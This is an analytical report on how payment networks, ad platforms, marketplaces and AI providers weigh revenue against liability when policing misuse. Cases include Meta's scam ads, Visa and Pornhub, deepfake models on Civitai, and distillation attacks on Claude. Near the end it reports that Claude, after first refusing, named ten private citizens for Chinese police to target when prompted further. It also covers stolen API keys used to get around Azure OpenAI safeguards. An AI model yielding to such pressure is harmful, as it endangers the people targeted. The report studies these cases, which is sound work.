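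Legal uncertainty explains the difference less well. If payment companies acted only once the law was clear, they should have been readier to act in January 2026 than in May 2025. The Take It Down Act's criminal ban on publishing intimate deepfakes took effect when the president signed it, around the time Civitai lost card payments. It had been in force for nearly eight months when Grok's images spread. Many of those images showed women in bikinis or underwear, which the Act may not cover. The law is clearer on the images of children, although Payment Expert points out that some federal prosecutions of AI-generated material depend on obscenity laws that defendants have challenged in court. Civitai lost card payments even though it was clearly legal for the most part.

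By January 2026, political changes had also made it riskier for a payment company to drop a firm owned by Elon Musk. In August 2025, President Trump signed an order against "debanking", which directed regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics or lawful business activities. A payment company that dropped a Musk firm could expect critics to cite that order. It could also expect a lawsuit, since X and xAI had already sued Apple. Ars Technica described American regulators as "mostly silent" about Grok at the time, so payment companies faced little political risk if they did nothing. Visa also had a commercial reason to be patient, because X had named it a year earlier as the first partner in its planned payment service, X Money.

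Merchant size and political risk could each explain why X kept card payments and Civitai lost them, and two merchants aren't enough to separate the explanations. Both also fit the hypothesis if they count as part of what a payment company stands to lose, though political retaliation is a loss from policing misuse rather than from tolerating it. An acquirer that expects retaliation could face a large fine for the misuse and still lose less by doing nothing.

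### What Visa did when judges changed its legal risk

The lawsuits over Pornhub offer a better test, because one company's legal exposure changed several times on known dates. Serena Fleites, who, like the woman in a nudified photograph, was not a customer, sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in June 2021. She said that when she was 14, her boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos of herself, then uploaded them to Pornhub without her knowledge.

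Her main claim against Visa rested on the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, a federal law that lets victims of sex trafficking sue some of those who profit from it. Visa replied that it had no dealings with the people who abused her. In July 2022, Judge Cormac Carney rejected the claim that Visa had itself taken part in a trafficking venture, but allowed the claim that it had conspired with MindGeek to profit from one.

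Visa suspended TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm, in August 2022, within a week of the ruling. Visa had stopped payments on Pornhub in 2020, but advertisers could still use Visa cards to buy space on MindGeek's sites through TrafficJunky. Visa's chief executive said that the ruling had created uncertainty about TrafficJunky's role. The advertising business and the criticism of MindGeek both predated the ruling, but Visa's chance of having to pay damages had risen, so this is probably the clearest evidence that the risk of liability affects a card network's conduct.

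Mastercard suspended TrafficJunky at the same time, although Fleites had not sued Mastercard. Mastercard said the ruling had alerted it to advertising revenue it had not known about, which would mean it acted on new information rather than a new legal risk. But it could also see that it might be sued next, and a company has good reason not to admit that it acted out of fear of a lawsuit.

Visa also tightened its general rules over the next two years. It introduced the Integrity Risk Program in April 2023, and in April 2024 it doubled the basic fine in its Brazilian rules from $25,000 to $50,000. Visa attributed the new programme to the growth of the payment industry, more complicated local laws and greater potential for illegal activity. It didn't mention the lawsuit, and the timing alone can't show that the lawsuit was a cause.

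In September 2025, a different judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa. *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a summary by the law firm Buchalter, explains that Fleites had not plausibly alleged that Visa knew of an unlawful aim, agreed to it and meant to further it. Continuing to do business with a company after hearing worrying reports about it was not enough. The judge let her rewrite some of the claims.

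She and 33 other plaintiffs did so, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu let the case continue. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had strengthened their allegations that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment while knowing the site hosted illegal material. Hsu again dismissed a separate state-law conspiracy claim, this time permanently, but allowed the federal trafficking claim and one under California's unfair-competition law to proceed. He also held that the plaintiffs could sue Visa for its part in their injuries because the company had "provided the financial infrastructure to sustain" MindGeek's operations, as quoted by Payments Dive. Visa, which is also a defendant in 14 related cases, declined to comment.

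Visa doesn't appear to have changed its public conduct after either ruling. It did not announce looser rules when it won in 2025 or stricter ones when it lost in 2026. This could count against the hypothesis, but the two rulings probably changed Visa's expected losses less than the 2022 ruling did. The 2025 dismissal allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint, and a bank or network would be unwise to dismantle its controls while they were preparing it. By July 2026, Visa had long since stopped the payments at issue, so it had nothing obvious left to suspend.

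Visa faced no live claim in the case when Grok's images spread in January 2026. A payment company that read the 2025 ruling closely would have learned that it could keep serving a merchant after reading bad news about it. This may have made it seem safer not to act against X, although nobody at Visa has said so.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Bowe, told Payments Dive that Visa had excused MindGeek from its merchant standards "because of the volume of transactions MindGeek generated". If the case gets far enough that Visa must hand over its internal documents, they could show whether he is right. If he is, the documents would be direct evidence that revenue weakens enforcement, a claim that so far rests mostly on inference from the outside.

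Even if Fleites wins, few victims of intimate deepfakes will benefit. Her claim depends on sex trafficking, which in American law generally involves a commercial sex act by a child, or by an adult under force, fraud or coercion. A woman whose colleague ran her holiday photograph through a nudify site would struggle to show that this happened to her. Visa therefore still faces almost no legal risk from her, and the card networks' fines remain the main financial reason for an acquirer to refuse the site.

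### A letter from 47 attorneys general

If payment companies failed to act only because they didn't know about nudify sites, telling them should have been enough to make them act. On 22 August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 American states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sellers of intimate deepfakes and the tools that make them (State Attorneys General, 2025). They pointed out that some of these sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their sites. They asked each company to describe how it finds and cuts off such sellers, "if at all", and to commit to doing more, including searching for the sellers itself as well as responding to reports.

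The attorneys general cited Civitai's loss of card processing as an example of what they hoped to see more often. But their letter set no deadline, accused nobody of breaking a law, mentioned no penalty, and stressed the payment companies' own free-speech rights. It therefore added very little to the companies' legal risk, although it gave them a great deal of information.

The Grok scandal came less than five months later and involved the kind of image the letter described, but the companies kept serving X. Visa's shareholders were due to consider a proposal at their 2026 meeting asking the company to report on how its payment systems might help people sell AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography. Bowyer Research, a shareholder advocacy group, supported the proposal. According to Payment Expert, Visa answered that its existing ban on illegal activity was sufficient.

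Payment Expert also gives the industry's argument that a payment for "digital content" reveals almost nothing about the picture the customer received, and that a company investigating every such payment would need to know a lot about its customers' private lives. This is a fair objection to inspecting single transactions, but a weaker one to checking what a merchant advertises, which Mastercard's approved monitoring firms already do.

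Mastercard has a set procedure for complaints when the injured party is a business. Under its *Anti-Piracy Policy*, a copyright or trademark owner can email the network with the address of the infringing product, evidence that the site takes Mastercard, proof of ownership, and copies of at least three earlier warnings to the site. A trade association can file on its members' behalf. Mastercard then requires the acquirer to investigate and report within five business days, and tells the complainant the result. If the sales infringed, the acquirer must make sure the merchant stops taking Mastercard for them.

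A woman who finds Mastercard's logo on a nudify site can complain too, since BRAM accepts referrals from "other stakeholders". The BRAM rules don't specify what evidence she should send, and they don't guarantee her a reply.

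## How do advertising sellers and marketplaces weigh revenue against enforcement?

Outsiders rarely see an intermediary's own estimates of what it earns from misuse and what it expects to pay for it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is an exception because Reuters published a Pulitzer-winning series based on its internal documents in late 2025. Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

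Meta disputes the first figure, which its spokesman, Andy Stone, called "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, later told an advertising conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That share of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue would still be $5 billion to $7 billion.

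### A fine smaller than the revenue

One of the documents anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. Another, from November 2024, said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. It concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. It also said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

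Even if the whole $1 billion came due in one year, Meta would pay about 14 cents for each dollar it earned from the riskiest ads. *L* would then be far below *r*, and the formula from the second section predicts no policing in that case, yet Meta did a good deal. Stone said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Executives also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. At 2024 revenue, the first cut alone would mean giving up about $4.6 billion, several times the expected fines.

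That comparison overstates what Meta gives up by blocking scam ads, because it sells ad space by auction. If it blocks a scammer who would have paid $10 for a slot and sells the slot to an honest advertiser for $9, it loses only $1. Besides facing fines, Meta could lose users and legitimate advertisers, neither of whom want scams on its platforms, according to Stone. The plan still followed legal risk quite closely, since executives chose to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon.

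In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would lose more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the scam ads with higher legal risk. The limit counted lost income from scammers (*r* in the formula) and from honest advertisers blocked by mistake (*f*). Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

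### Banning suspects or charging them more

Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Of the advertisers banned at exactly 95% certainty, one in 20 would be honest. A company that cared only about its own money would choose this threshold if losing an honest advertiser cost it 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one, for example $1,900 against $100. Fraud victims would presumably set the threshold much lower.

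Meta gave large advertisers more chances than small ones. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed active. False alarms alone can hardly explain 500 strikes, though some difference is reasonable because a large honest advertiser places more ads and will attract more false alarms.

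Meta charged likely scammers more to win an ad auction when it was less than 95% certain of fraud, a kind of price that Hua and Spier's main analysis excludes. These "penalty bids" priced some scammers out but earned Meta more from each scam ad that still ran. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. However, Meta keeps the surcharge, and none of it goes to the people who lose their savings to the remaining ads.

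Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more, and later cut ties. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

### China, Taiwan and Google

Meta's record in China suggests that difficulty detecting fraud was not the main obstacle to stopping it. Chinese companies can't reach Chinese users through Facebook, but they spend heavily on ads aimed at people abroad. Meta estimated that 19% of its 2024 revenue from China, or more than $3 billion, came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

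Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the big Chinese agencies behind a new wave of banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". This is very direct evidence for the revenue part of the hypothesis.

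Taiwan provides the best test of how the threat of fines affects enforcement, because the penalty there changed while Meta's managers and technology stayed the same. In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators were unhappy with how it used that time. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

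Meta had known for at least a year what the regulators wanted, so new information can't explain the change. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported larger falls, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in impersonation ads, but it counted particular kinds of scam over a longer period and had also built its own AI system to scan Meta's ads.

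Many of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead. Scammers often select several countries at once, and when Meta's system could not show an ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and its staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too. Exposure in one country therefore changed how Meta treated users there, but left users elsewhere somewhat worse off.

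Google's behavior is harder to explain with this hypothesis. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, before most governments asked for anything similar, and had reached more than 90% by 2025. Meta's staff estimated that the same step would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and the company decided to wait until lawmakers forced it. The two companies sell ads under largely the same laws. A Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google reported removing 415 million scam ads in 2024, though neither company publishes how many it misses. Google may have had more to lose from distrustful users, or its managers may just have made a different choice.

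Meta has since moved closer to Google's approach. Verified advertisers accounted for 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and Meta aims for 90% by the end of 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls out new features for scam protection*. The Reuters stories and the threat of regulation both preceded that target, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Borrowed faces

Meta's estimates do not separate ads made with AI from other ads, but deepfakes suit this kind of fraud because a familiar face persuades people to click. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) describes Instagram ads that used AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, a Goldman Sachs strategist, to draw investors into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. In Japan, scammers generated celebrity endorsements.

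In 2022, Meta told its staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, on the grounds that these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. Lefouili and Madio's argument predicts this, since a platform has more reason to protect outsiders who also bring it business. Meta did less to protect ordinary users. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. In one case, hackers used a Canadian air force recruiter's account to promote a cryptocurrency scam under her name. She estimated that Meta received over 100 reports before it took the account down. By then, one former colleague had lost C$40,000.

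Meta's own AI can improve a scam ad. Jeff Horwitz, the lead reporter on the Reuters series, bought ads asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered him ten variants with AI-generated people and new text, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz declined them because Reuters doesn't allow its reporters to make false statements.

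Ads for nudify apps rarely deceive the customers they attract. Meta nevertheless removed over 344,000 such ads between November 2025 and January 2026 and sent legal warnings to 46 companies, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This is more than the hypothesis would predict from Meta's legal exposure alone. Meta acted after a year in which the news site Indicator repeatedly found thousands of these ads on its platforms, including some that openly offered to erase anyone's clothes.

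### What regulators and courts have done since

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) faults Meta for failing to properly assess the risk from scam ads, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures, and for weak measures against the fake accounts behind them. The Commission wants Meta to know who its advertisers are. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

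American governments have started to sue Meta over scam ads. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025, and Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, followed in May 2026. The county's outside lawyers rely on the $7 billion estimate from Meta's documents (BLB&G, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, 2026). Meta replied that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in the past year and would fight the case, according to Legal Reader. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Returning the profits would remove *r* as well as raise *L*, as the model requires for the best level of policing.

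These cases could cost Meta far more than its staff assumed in 2024. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case did not involve scam ads, but the state used claims about deceiving the public to win 25 times the penalties Meta expected for those ads.

Private victims have had little success in court so far. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses two rulings that Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued on the same day in March 2026. Both cases involved Facebook ads that lured people into buying worthless Chinese stocks. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false statements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect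 Meta from that claim at this stage. In *Suddeth*, people whose faces the scammers had used complained only that Meta had amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claim.

The investors' early success ended in June, when Seeborg dismissed their case because a 1998 federal law bars this kind of state-law claim about false statements in stock sales. The claim fell under that law if Meta had helped write the ads, and it failed anyway if Meta's words didn't matter. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. This obstacle applies only to securities, so a buyer of the nonexistent pans in the first section might get further if Meta's AI had written part of the ad.

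The television cook whose face was used to sell the pans has a weaker position in California but might do better in Pennsylvania. In August, a California judge called Meta's arguments against two impersonated financial professionals "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania let a Philadelphia newsreader pursue Facebook over a dating ad that used her photograph. It treated her right to control the commercial use of her image as intellectual property, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The federal appeals court that covers California limits that exception to federal intellectual property.

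Meta's contract with its users gives them little help either. In a separate appeal, Meta argued that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping misleading content from every user (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Ben Winters, who writes for the Consumer Federation of America, says Meta has cited the same terms, along with Section 230, in its defense against the federation's suit. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* advised banks not to expect the lawsuits to bring relief soon, if at all.

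### Amazon, Etsy and eBay

Unlike an advertising seller, a goods marketplace handles the sale and usually promises to refund a cheated buyer. At a 15% commission, Amazon makes $15 on a $100 handbag, but it can lose the full $100 if the bag is fake and the seller has vanished. Brand owners can also sue, and few other misuses create a risk of both refunds and lawsuits.

| Misuse | Refunds | Lawsuits by brand owners |
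|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | The full price, if the seller can't repay it | A serious risk once the marketplace knows of a particular fake |
| AI-generated book sold under a real author's name | Small, because the bookseller often still holds the author's share | Possible if the author has a trademark or the book copies her text |
| Fake reviews | Indirect, when buyers return disappointing goods | Unlikely |
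| Intimate deepfake sold as a print or download | Almost none, because the buyer is content | Almost none, unless it copies a photograph whose owner objects |

Counterfeits also seem to get the most attention. Amazon reported spending more than $1.2 billion and employing over 15,000 people in 2023 to fight counterfeits, fraud and other abuse. *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), an American appeals court ruling, recorded that eBay removed most listings within 12 hours of a brand owner's complaint. Tiffany lost because eBay was not liable for knowing in general that some sellers dealt in fakes, though it would have been liable if it had kept serving sellers it knew were selling them. The judges also noted that eBay had its own reason to act because deceived buyers complained to it.

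European law is stricter. In a case brought by the shoemaker Louboutin, the European Union's highest court held in 2022 that Amazon could itself infringe a trademark if shoppers might think it was the seller. Amazon shows its own logo beside other companies' listings and often ships their goods, which makes this mistake more likely.

In 2023, the author Jane Friedman found several apparently AI-generated books on Amazon that carried her name but that she had not written. When she complained, Amazon asked for a trademark registration number. She had none, and Amazon closed the case. It removed the books after her account of the episode spread online.

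Amazon loses little when it refunds a fake book. It typically keeps about $3 from the sale of a $9.99 e-book and pays the author's share about two months later, so a refund usually costs it no more than the $3. Its subscription service divides a monthly fund among authors according to pages read, so a fake book there takes money mostly from other authors. Amazon now asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but doesn't share the answer with readers. In 2023, it also limited each author to three new titles a day, which hardly affects people who write without AI. Etsy permits AI art made from a seller's own prompts and, since 2024, has required sellers to disclose it in the listing. On eBay, a buyer has no claim under the money-back guarantee if the seller honestly described an AI print, because the print matches its description.

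Fake reviews lead to few refunds and may even increase a marketplace's sales, yet Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fakes in 2023. An American ban on fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, took effect only in October 2024 and generally spares sites that merely host them. Amazon presumably feared that shoppers would stop trusting its ratings. A long investigation by Britain's competition authority then led Amazon to commit formally, in 2025, to tougher action against businesses that buy reviews.

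All three marketplaces broadly prohibit pornography, and eBay closed its adults-only section in 2021, so their written rules exclude most intimate deepfakes. If a marketplace removes a listing for one as quickly as a listing for a fake handbag, it must have a reason other than the two kinds of exposure in the table.

### When Amazon pays for a stranger's product

American courts disagree over whether Amazon must pay when a product sold by another company on its site injures someone. These cases raise Shavell's problem directly, because the seller is often judgment-proof, meaning it can't be made to pay damages. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back at her. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law. The full court set that ruling aside when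 it agreed to rehear the case, and the parties then settled.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court made Amazon strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package, and the court held that Section 230 was no defence because the claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale. A year later, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the case of a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the remote and so was not a seller under Texas law.

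In September 2021, soon after these cases, Amazon began offering to pay injury and property claims of up to $1,000 without charging the seller, and it tightened its insurance requirements for larger sellers. The timing fits the hypothesis, although Amazon did not attribute the change to the rulings. The new policy also gave customers a reason to take small claims to Amazon instead of a court.

These rulings do little for people harmed by AI-generated books. In 2023, mushroom experts warned that foraging guides on Amazon, apparently written by AI, could get readers killed. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a conventional mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. The same reasoning probably protects marketplaces.

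### Sites that share AI models

Model-sharing sites give away most of what they host, so they usually have no commission or refunds to consider. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how this affected models that imitate real people. Most of these models are small add-on files that adapt a general image generator to one face. A user can make one with about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

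The researchers collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". The models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample, drawn from Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, they labelled about 2,000 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% depicted women.

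| Share of popular models that imitate a real person | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Stable Diffusion | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Based on Flux, a newer generator | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |

The gap between the sites is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted only add-on files on Civitai, the format people mostly use for deepfakes. The sites' rules also differed. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban the models that produce them, so an uploader could post a model of an actress with a fully clothed sample picture, tag it "sexy" and stay within Civitai's rules.

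Civitai appears to have earned very little directly from these models. Users tipped the uploaders about $1,500 in total, in a site currency that Civitai sells. The models probably mattered more for attracting visitors, some of whom paid for memberships or for generating images on the site.

The models would have been easy to detect because the uploaders had labelled them. One user had posted 975, so banning the most active accounts would have slowed the supply. Civitai did act against models optimised for child sexual abuse material. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children. Both the harm and the criminal penalties are more severe in that case, so we can't tell which moved the company. But its actions show that it could keep a category of model off its site when it wanted to.

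The count stops in December 2024, when users uploaded almost 2,400 new celebrity models. After Civitai banned these models in May 2025, thousands of the deleted files appeared on Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited them.

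## What do cloud hosts and AI model providers police, and at whose cost?

Cloud hosts and AI model providers mostly charge by use, such as per hour of computing or per page of output, and they pay for the chips and electricity each sale uses. Whether they make or lose money on an abuser therefore depends largely on how the abuser pays.

Suppose a provider charges $100 for use that costs it $40 to supply. If an abuser pays with his own card, the provider makes $60. If he uses a stolen card, its owner disputes the charge and the provider loses $40. He may instead steal an API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to the service and identifies the account to bill. The $100 then appears on that customer's bill, and the provider can either insist on payment and risk losing the customer, or waive the charge and bear the $40 cost itself. With a flat-rate subscription, the provider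 can lose money even when the abuser pays. If he pays $200 a month for use that costs $1,000 to supply, the provider loses $800.

Model providers can also lose business to competitors that train cheaper models on their models' answers. The cost of lawsuits by victims is harder to estimate, because it is unsettled whether Section 230 covers what a company's own model generates. A 2025 Arkansas law described by Ding and colleagues lets the state's attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, but few states have a similar law. The hypothesis therefore predicts that these companies will fight theft and copying hardest and do less about paying customers who harm strangers.

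### Stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to generate forbidden material with Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which it calls Storm-2139, resold the access to people who made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

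Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December and asked to seize their infrastructure and software. CyberScoop reported that the group's customers had made thousands of images that broke the rules. In February 2025, Microsoft named four developers living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

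It is unclear whether Microsoft or its customers paid for the stolen use, but the theft hurt Microsoft's business either way. A lawsuit across several countries costs far more than closing accounts, so Microsoft seems to have enforced heavily where it bore a loss. But the law also limited its choices, because the company could sue over the theft but not over the injury to the celebrities. If the group had paid for its own accounts, the images would have been just as harmful, and Microsoft would have had a much weaker case.

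### Rivals that copy a model

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but forbid competitors to distill them. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax.

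In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

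At a guessed price of six cents each, those exchanges would have been worth about $9 million. Some of the accounts used stolen cards, so Anthropic would have collected less. A rival that sells similar abilities at a lower price could take far more business than that. *L* is therefore much larger than *r* in the second section's formula, and the model predicts a strong response.

Besides closing accounts, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, to detect copying. It also began to show customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, limited what new accounts can change in the middle of a conversation, and required some users to prove their identity. Early results suggested that copiers could collect 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The measures also burdened honest customers, because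 some developers had to update their software and the classifiers could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

In early July, OpenAI first saw a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It publicly blamed Moonshot on 30 September. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, placed the accusation in the context of growing competition between Washington and Beijing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

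The US government also helped the providers. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The agencies advised American providers to watch for unusually heavy use, share information about suspected copiers and subtly alter the answers they give them. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported.

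None of the three American companies appears to have sued a Chinese lab over copying. A judgment would be hard to collect in China, and it is doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers. Publicity may be more useful to them than a lawsuit. Anthropic argues that the copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. It also argues that the loss isn't only its own, because copied models lose the safeguards against weapons and hacking.

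### Fraud and propaganda by paying customers

Anthropic's September report also describes misuse that hurt people who had no dealings with the company. One Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as invented characters on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 characters sent 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their members as human and sold coins that users spent to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired some real people, mostly for video calls.

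The users lost the money, while Anthropic lost little or nothing. Anthropic still banned the accounts of the studio and its employees, gave Apple and Google details of the app listings, and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

Anthropic may have protected the dating apps' users partly as a by-product of protecting itself, so this case is weaker evidence of concern for strangers than it seems. The studio got its access through resellers that evade Anthropic's ban on use in China, and these resellers also serve the companies that copy Claude. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general action against fraudulent accounts.

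The case of the French advertising agency LKM Company is a better test of why providers police misuse, because Anthropic sells in France and doesn't accuse the agency of stealing access. The agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and changed its political line to suit its clients. Misled readers had no claim against Anthropic. Anthropic's investigators still found the operation, banned the agency and published its name, apparently before the sites had attracted many readers. A provider concerned only with refunds, fines and damages would have had no reason to pay for that investigation.

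Outsiders prompted at least one of the other bans. A group called All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian who used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own systems detected a Turkish company selling an election-manipulation service that targeted Malaysia and had about 1,000 fake accounts on X.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and says they are not typical. It gives no estimate of how much misuse it misses. It admits that Claude, after first refusing to produce a report for Chinese police on people they wanted to suppress, named ten private citizens to target when prompted further. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

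None of the report's seven categories covers intimate deepfakes. That is understandable for Anthropic, because Claude does not produce photographs, but other companies' models do. Ding and colleagues cite the magazine *WIRED*'s finding that people had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but imposes no similar duty for fake nudes of adults.

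| Misuse | Who bore most of the loss | Account bans | Lawsuit | Technical change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Azure keys | Microsoft or its customers, and the celebrities | Microsoft cut off the stolen access | Yes, with a request to seize infrastructure | Stronger safeguards | Four developers named |
| Copying of Claude | Anthropic | Thousands | Apparently none | Changes that affect honest customers too, and identity checks | Rivals named; senators told |
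| Fake dating apps | The apps' users | Yes | None reported | General improvements to safeguards | Details sent to Apple, Google and AI companies |
| Fake news sites | Readers and the people written about | Yes | None reported | New detection of similar behaviour | Agency named |

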